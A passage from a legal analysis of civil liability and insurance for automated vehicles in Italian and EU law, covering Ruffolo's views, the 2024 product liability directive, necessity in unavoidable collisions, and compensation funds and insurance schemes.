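Ruffolo also mentions longer time limits as a reason to prefer Article 2050. Claimants ordinarily have five years instead of three, with no ten-year cut-off. The gain may be smaller for road accidents, because the Civil Code sets a two-year limit for harm caused by vehicles in circulation, and a manufacturer would certainly invoke it.

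### Does official approval protect the manufacturer?

Ruffolo and Enrico Al Mureden compared Italy with the United States in their 2019 article. According to Procida Mirabelli di Lauro, Ruffolo treats technical standards as a minimum, so a car that breaks them is defective, but a car that meets them may be defective too. Al Mureden, by contrast, describes an American solution under which a product that complies with federal standards is not defective.

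American law protects car manufacturers less than that summary suggests. Under the federal vehicle safety statute, complying with a standard does not exempt anyone from common-law liability. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court barred a claim over a missing airbag because federal regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of restraint systems. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), it allowed a claim over a type of seat belt that the standard permitted, because leaving that choice open was not an important federal objective. Compliance therefore defeats a claim that would frustrate a federal policy, but otherwise the injured person can usually proceed. This rule is closer to Ruffolo's position than the contrast between the two co-authors implies.

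### What the new directive changes

Directive 2024/2853 writes part of the liability for algorithms into legislation, though not for cars already sold. Campaci notes that the directive expressly includes software in its definition of a product. It also recognises intangible components, so a company that supplies defective driving software can be liable as a component manufacturer.

The directive does not go as far as Ruffolo. Its preamble treats software developers as manufacturers but excludes mere source code as information. The directive also does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A researcher who publishes a learning method is therefore unlikely to owe Carlo anything, even if a carmaker later builds on it.

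The directive's treatment of learning comes close to Ruffolo's idea of missing limits. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale, and according to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. The directive also makes proof easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

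The development-risk defence survives, but it covers less. The relevant knowledge now includes what could be discovered while the manufacturer still controlled the product, for instance through software updates. If Anna had bought her car in 2027 and the manufacturer was still updating it in 2029, discoveries made in between would count. The manufacturer also could not plead that the defect was absent at the time of sale if it arose from an update, or from the lack of one needed for safety, and this was within the manufacturer's control. The existence of a better update would not by itself prove a defect.

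These changes achieve much of what Ruffolo wanted from Article 2050, but they also make his use of it harder to defend. The directive preserves non-contractual claims under national law only if they rest on something other than a product's defectiveness. It also lets states remove the development-risk defence for particular categories of product, if the public interest justifies it and the measure is proportionate. Italy could openly remove the defence for automated cars, which weakens the case for a court removing it by interpretation.

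Italy left transposition of the directive late. The implementing decree was on the Council of Ministers' agenda on 4 August 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Consiglio ministri*. On 16 September, the Justice Committee of the Chamber of Deputies was still hearing consumer representatives, lawyers and professors on the draft, according to Radio Radicale's *Commissione Giustizia della Camera* (2026). If a state misses the deadline, a victim cannot enforce a directive directly against a private manufacturer, but judges must interpret national law in line with it as far as the wording allows.

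### High-risk AI and dangerous activities

In 2022 Ruffolo expected the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, to support the use of Article 2050. He argued that if the Act classed some vehicle AI as high-risk and imposed safety measures in advance, the legislature would in effect have recognised the activity as dangerous, and the article would apply.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, only partly supports Ruffolo's argument. AI that serves as a safety component of a vehicle can count as high-risk if the vehicle needs third-party approval under EU law. But the Act exempts such systems from nearly all of its obligations. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future rules under the vehicle-approval legislation. Ruffolo's argument omits a similar exemption for vehicles that was already in the 2021 proposal.

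In any case, it is doubtful that a product counts as dangerous just because the Act classes it as high-risk. The Act also gives that classification to some software that sorts job applications or marks exams, because it affects people's rights. Nobody would call those uses dangerous activities in the sense that made gas cylinder makers liable. Carlo's lawyer could cite the classification as an argument, but would still have to prove that the car itself is dangerous.

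## Who bears the loss when a collision is unavoidable or nobody is liable?

Most of the claims discussed so far depend on a careless driver, a defective car or an activity that a court will call dangerous. Some crashes involve none of these. A car may be certain to hit someone, with only the choice of victim left open, or it may injure someone even though everyone took care and every part worked. Ruffolo relies on the state of necessity for the first case and mainly on insurance for the second.

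### The driver's choice

Under Article 54 of the Criminal Code, a person is not punished for an act they were forced to commit to save themselves or someone else from an immediate danger of serious personal harm. They must not have caused the danger voluntarily or been able to avoid it another way, and the act must be proportionate to the danger.

Ruffolo applies this to a driver who can either run over careless pedestrians or steer off the road and die. The driver may make the "selfish" choice, saving himself and his passengers, or the "heroic" one, saving the pedestrians. Ruffolo treats necessity as a justification, which makes the act lawful, rather than an excuse, which would only spare the driver blame for an unlawful act.

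Ruffolo argues that since the law doesn't require a human driver to die for strangers, no autopilot may impose that sacrifice. A car that does so may be a defective product, for which the manufacturer would have to pay. He also rejects older proposals to make cars save the most children or the most years of expected life, and notes that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving condemned that criterion as age discrimination. As long as people and software share the roads, he wants the software to drive as the law requires a careful human to drive.

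Ruffolo objects that a murderer could exploit a rule requiring cars to spare pedestrians at their occupants' expense. To kill the user of an automated car, the murderer would only have to wait near a ravine and step in front of the car, perhaps holding two children. The car would swerve to avoid them and go over the edge.

The example is a good argument against a rule that saves the greater number of people, since the children make it three lives against one. But it doesn't show that a car should favour its occupants. A car that brakes as hard as it can and stays in its lane also thwarts the murderer, and its software doesn't need to rank lives.

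Passengers are a harder case for Ruffolo. He accepts that a human driver may make the heroic choice even when it also kills passengers, who had no say in it. A taxi driver could then lawfully sacrifice a passenger to save others, while a robotaxi could not. Ruffolo also doesn't mention a rule in the German commission's 2017 report that people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who don't. This rule is as strong an objection to a selfish program as his own argument is to a heroic one.

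### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, propose leaving the decision to the person in the car, who would choose in advance between altruistic, impartial and egoistic settings. The manufacturer would only have to offer the settings and make sure that the car obeyed them.

Ruffolo thinks this would solve some problems and create others. He has three objections.

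1. The setting resembles a living will, and it concerns rights that a person may not be free to give up in advance.
2. The driver may not be the person who chose. If Bruno selects the altruistic setting and lends the car to Anna, she could die because of a knob she didn't know existed.
3. Necessity may justify only a decision taken while the danger is present. A decision to kill, programmed months earlier, may have no justification at all.

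The first objection applies mainly to the altruistic setting, since someone who chooses the egoistic one gives up nothing of their own. The second is the easiest to answer, because the car could prompt each driver to choose a setting at the start of each trip, although a family travelling together would still have to share one. The third applies to every setting, and Ruffolo gives it the most weight.

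He supports it with a judgment of the German Constitutional Court of 15 February 2006. A statute had allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner that the hijackers meant to use as a weapon. The Court struck it down because it violated the dignity and the right to life of the innocent people aboard, even if they had only minutes to live. Ruffolo concludes that someone might lawfully make such a decision in the emergency itself, but that the state can't set it beforehand as a rule of engagement. The Court, more cautiously, left open how the criminal law would judge a person who shot the aircraft down anyway.

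The analogy is imperfect, because the German statute concerned killing by the state, while a private person sets the knob. But if the objection is sound, it also applies to cars without a knob. A manufacturer that programs every car to protect its occupants, even if that means hitting a pedestrian, has also made the decision in advance and while in no danger. Ruffolo explains why the heroic autopilot is unlawful but never says what would make the selfish one lawful. His best answer is probably the standard of the careful human driver. Under that standard, the car would brake and keep to its lane in most emergencies, without selecting a victim.

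### Should the legislature choose?

Ruffolo cites the 2021 book by Guido Calabresi and Enrico Al Mureden as agreeing with him on necessity, but their 2020 writing supports only part of his position. They agree that necessity covers sudden reactions that nobody can plan, and so does not cover programmed decisions. Ruffolo treats this as an objection to programming the choice, while they treat it as a reason for the legislature to make the choice.

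They argue that someone has to decide before the car is sold, so the decision can rest on a scientific cost-benefit analysis, with advice from ethics committees. They compare it to other "tragic choices", Calabresi's term for decisions in which a society openly accepts that some people will lose their health or their lives. They expect the legislature to protect the greater number of people, knowing that a smaller number will be seriously harmed or killed. They think commentators have exaggerated the moral obstacle.

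In the American litigation over the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank was likely to explode in a collision, Ford argued that a safer design would have cost too much. The jury awarded punitive damages on top of compensation. A manufacturer that has to justify to a court how it weighed lives against costs would probably prefer to rely on a statute.

A statute based on counting lives would let the murderer at the ravine succeed, and an Italian court that followed the German reasoning might strike it down. The comparison with other public choices about risk is also looser than Calabresi and Al Mureden suggest. Unlike a speed limit, which reduces deaths without singling anyone out, a program that steers into one person to spare three singles out a victim. A legislature could avoid this by requiring cars to minimise collisions and impact speeds and forbidding them to select between people.

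### What the victim of a necessary act receives

Ruffolo writes that the rules on necessity are enough to free the driver from liability. His discussion of cars doesn't mention Article 2045 of the Civil Code, which entitles the victim to an indemnity if certain conditions are met. These conditions are largely the same as those of Article 54. The judge sets a fair amount, which is less than ordinary damages because the victim has no right to recover the whole loss.

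Suppose lightning brings a tree down in front of Anna's car. She swerves to save herself and hits Carlo, a cyclist, whose injuries would ordinarily entitle him to €200,000 in damages. If the swerve counts as an act of necessity, a judge might instead award him an indemnity of €80,000 or €150,000, as no formula sets the amount. Anna's insurer could also dispute its duty to pay, because the Insurance Code ties compulsory cover to liability under Article 2054, and the indemnity is owed under a different article.

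Article 2045 presupposes a person whom necessity compelled to act, and there would be none if software had been driving and made the same swerve. Carlo might then recover everything from the manufacturer if a court sees the programming as an unjustified decision to hit cyclists, or nothing if it sees a sound car reacting properly to a chance event. The partial payment that the civil code provides for human emergencies could therefore disappear when software is driving.

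### Why leave the risk with the manufacturer?

Ruffolo's economic argument for leaving the risk with manufacturers is that owners who had to bear it would be reluctant to buy. He gives no figures and does not account for the fact that buyers pay for the risk either way. If a manufacturer expects accident claims of €300 per car, it will try to add €300 to the price, and if the owner bears the same risk, the insurance premium should rise by about as much. Moving the risk to owners discourages sales only if buyers fear an uncertain liability more than a higher price, or if insurers find the risk harder to estimate than the manufacturer does.

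Prevention is a better reason, because a manufacturer can correct the software in every car it has sold and an owner can't. Pellegatta quotes Antonio Albanese's point that leaving the cost with owners would make the people least able to prevent the accident pay for it.

Pellegatta also considers whether liability will slow innovation. Manufacturers might delay new systems if they face heavy claims, but people may also refuse to buy a car if they must answer for behaviour they can't influence. He finds the second effect more convincing, partly because Mercedes-Benz and Volvo have publicly offered to bear the risks of automated driving, as has BYD for a level 4 parking system. These offers are partly marketing, as he says, and they show what companies think buyers worry about.

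The offers don't extend to assisted driving, where the human remains in control. Pellegatta observes that this stage suits manufacturers very well, because they can test advanced systems on the road while the driver's duty to supervise shields them from most claims. The level 2 Tesla system that Italy approved in November 2026 is one example. Keeping the present rules, as Ruffolo recommends, would therefore leave manufacturers with a reason to stop at level 2.

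### Event insurance

Even strict liability for defects does not compensate the victim when there is no defect. For accidents in which nobody is liable, Ruffolo suggests compulsory event insurance, which pays because an accident has happened. It could pay less than full damages but still cover a meaningful part of the victim's loss. As an alternative, he mentions a fund, an idea also raised at EU level. Certain manufacturers would finance the fund through contributions or a kind of tax.

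Ruffolo writes that the manufacturers who pay might not be those with the most automated products, and adds "anzi…" ("on the contrary…"), which suggests that he means those with less automated ones. He doesn't explain why. Presumably, if automated cars are safer, a levy on conventional cars would fall on the more dangerous ones and encourage people to switch. That would fit his concern about discouraging buyers, but it would also make the manufacturers of ordinary cars pay for accidents caused by their competitors' software.

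Ruffolo's proposal is only a few sentences long and leaves out most of the decisions that matter to an insurer. He doesn't say whether the owner or the manufacturer buys the policy, or whether it covers the person in the driving seat as well as people outside the car. He sets no cap or percentage. He also doesn't say whether an insurer that has paid can recover the money from a manufacturer whose product later turns out to be defective. Without that right, owners would pay for defects through their premiums, which is the shift he warns against.

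The policy is supposed to pay "in the absence of liability", but establishing that nobody is liable can take years of litigation. A workable scheme would have to pay first and determine responsibility afterwards. British legislation of 2018 does this for automated cars. If a car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victims, generally including the insured person, and may then claim against whoever was responsible.

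In Cerini and Pisani Tedesco's *Smart mobility, smart cars e intelligenza artificiale* (2019), Diana Cerini says that lawmakers must first identify which risks need cover, some of it perhaps compulsory, and decide whether the new cover would replace the driver's liability insurance. Ruffolo wants event insurance in addition to liability cover, but he says no more than that.

### A fund financed by carmakers

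Calabresi and Al Mureden describe a more complete plan, which they call Market Enterprise Responsibility. Two American law professors, Abraham and Rabin (2019), devised it in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* calls it *Manufacturer* Enterprise Responsibility, which describes the idea better. The reasoning there is that once people do very little driving, they will have few chances to drive negligently, and the vehicles will cause most of the remaining accidents. According to Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors review recent scholarship, the scheme would start when highly automated vehicles make up 25 per cent of the fleet.

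Calabresi and Al Mureden describe a fund that manufacturers would pay into in proportion to their market share. It would automatically compensate occupants, pedestrians and other bystanders for harm caused by self-driving vehicles, even in the few cases where human error played a part. It would also cover an owner hurt alone in their own car, who has no claim under Article 2054.

Calabresi and Al Mureden point out that Italy already has something similar to the American plan. Owners pay premiums according to the risk they bring onto the road, and insurers compensate victims from the pooled premiums. Under the American plan, manufacturers would fund the pool instead. They think this could work in Europe only under rules common to all EU states, so Italy could not simply adopt it on its own.

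Market share is a crude measure of risk. Two companies that each sell 100,000 cars would pay the same even if one's cars crashed twice as often, so the safer company would subsidise the other. Contributions based on each manufacturer's accident record would preserve more of the incentive to build safer cars, which Ruffolo wants to protect.

### Procida Mirabelli di Lauro on insurance

Procida Mirabelli di Lauro would keep the claim against the vehicle's side and make it almost impossible to defeat. As the driver's role fades, he expects the risk to pass to the car's custodian, who may be its owner or lessee, and in practice to the custodian's insurer. He calls the first paragraph of Article 2054 a brontosaurus and first suggests replacing it with the custodian's rule in Article 2051, which allows the defence of a chance event. For self-driving vehicles, however, he prefers compulsory insurance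 based on absolute liability, under which even a chance event is no defence.

His model is the French traffic accident law of 1985. Drivers and custodians can't plead *force majeure* (an overwhelming outside event) or the act of a third party against a victim. An injured pedestrian loses the claim only if their own inexcusable fault was the sole cause of the accident. Children and some other vulnerable victims keep their claim even then, unless they deliberately sought the harm. The insurer must make an offer within eight months.

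He chooses this over first-party insurance, in which people insure themselves against their own injuries. First-party insurance would protect everyone inside the car without any dispute about liability, but it might leave pedestrians, cyclists and scooter riders without adequate cover, because they have no comparable duty to insure. With third-party insurance, by contrast, a driver who is the only victim gets nothing without buying extra cover.

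His larger ideal is social security financed from general taxation, similar to New Zealand's original accident scheme of 1974, partly because of the cost of private insurance. He cites an estimate by the Pearson Commission, a British inquiry of the 1970s, that each dollar reaching a victim cost insurers another 85 cents. American studies put the extra cost at $1.07 for motor accidents and $1.25 for defective products. The figures are old, but the difference between motor and product claims is relevant to Ruffolo's case. If product claims cost more to run, it makes sense for a motor insurer to pay the victim first, even where the manufacturer should bear the final cost.

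The schemes differ most when nobody has done anything wrong. In the fallen-tree example, the software is driving and works as designed, but the swerve injures both Carlo and Anna, who owns the car and is alone in it.

| Scheme | Carlo, the cyclist | Anna, the owner | Who pays in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present Italian rules | Possibly nothing | Nothing without optional cover | Vehicle owners |
| Event insurance (Ruffolo) | Part of his loss | Depends on whether the policy covers occupants | Not specified |
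| Enterprise responsibility (Abraham and Rabin) | Compensation from the fund | Compensation from the fund | Manufacturers, by market share |
| Absolute liability (Procida Mirabelli di Lauro) | Full damages from Anna's insurer | Nothing without optional cover | Vehicle owners |

Event insurance would therefore add most for Anna, provided that it covers her. For Carlo, absolute liability would be more generous.

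### Insuring automated cars in 2026

Procida Mirabelli di Lauro notes that Italy's 2018 Smart Road decree requires test vehicles to carry at least four times the minimum insurance cover for the same vehicle without its automated system. This raises the amount available but doesn't allow more people to claim, because the policy is still ordinary liability insurance.

Pellegatta points out that compulsory insurance for cars in general use doesn't cover the owner's possible liability as custodian for harm that no defect caused. A victim could win the case and still receive nothing if the owner has no money, because the insurer has no duty to pay. Pellegatta proposes extending compulsory insurance to this liability. This is a smaller reform than event insurance, and it would help many of the same victims, though not the injured owner.

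Pellegatta also expects manufacturers to insure the automated system, voluntarily or because the law makes them, while owners keep their own policies. He argues that two policies need not cost much more than one in the long run, because automated driving should cause fewer accidents and the manufacturer's policy would apply only while the system is driving. However, a manufacturer selling a car doesn't know how long or how far it will run. Leasing and subscriptions would help, since the company could adjust the charge as its insurance costs change. It could also sell automated driving by the trip and activate the cover only for that trip. But people who pay each time may drive themselves to save money, which would reduce the safety benefit that justified the technology.

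Directive 2021/2118 on motor insurance, which Italy implemented in 2023, doesn't settle these questions. It clarified which vehicles and uses need cover and protected victims when an insurer becomes insolvent, but it kept compulsory insurance tied to civil liability. It also requires the European Commission to report by December 2030 on how the rules work for autonomous and semi-autonomous vehicles.
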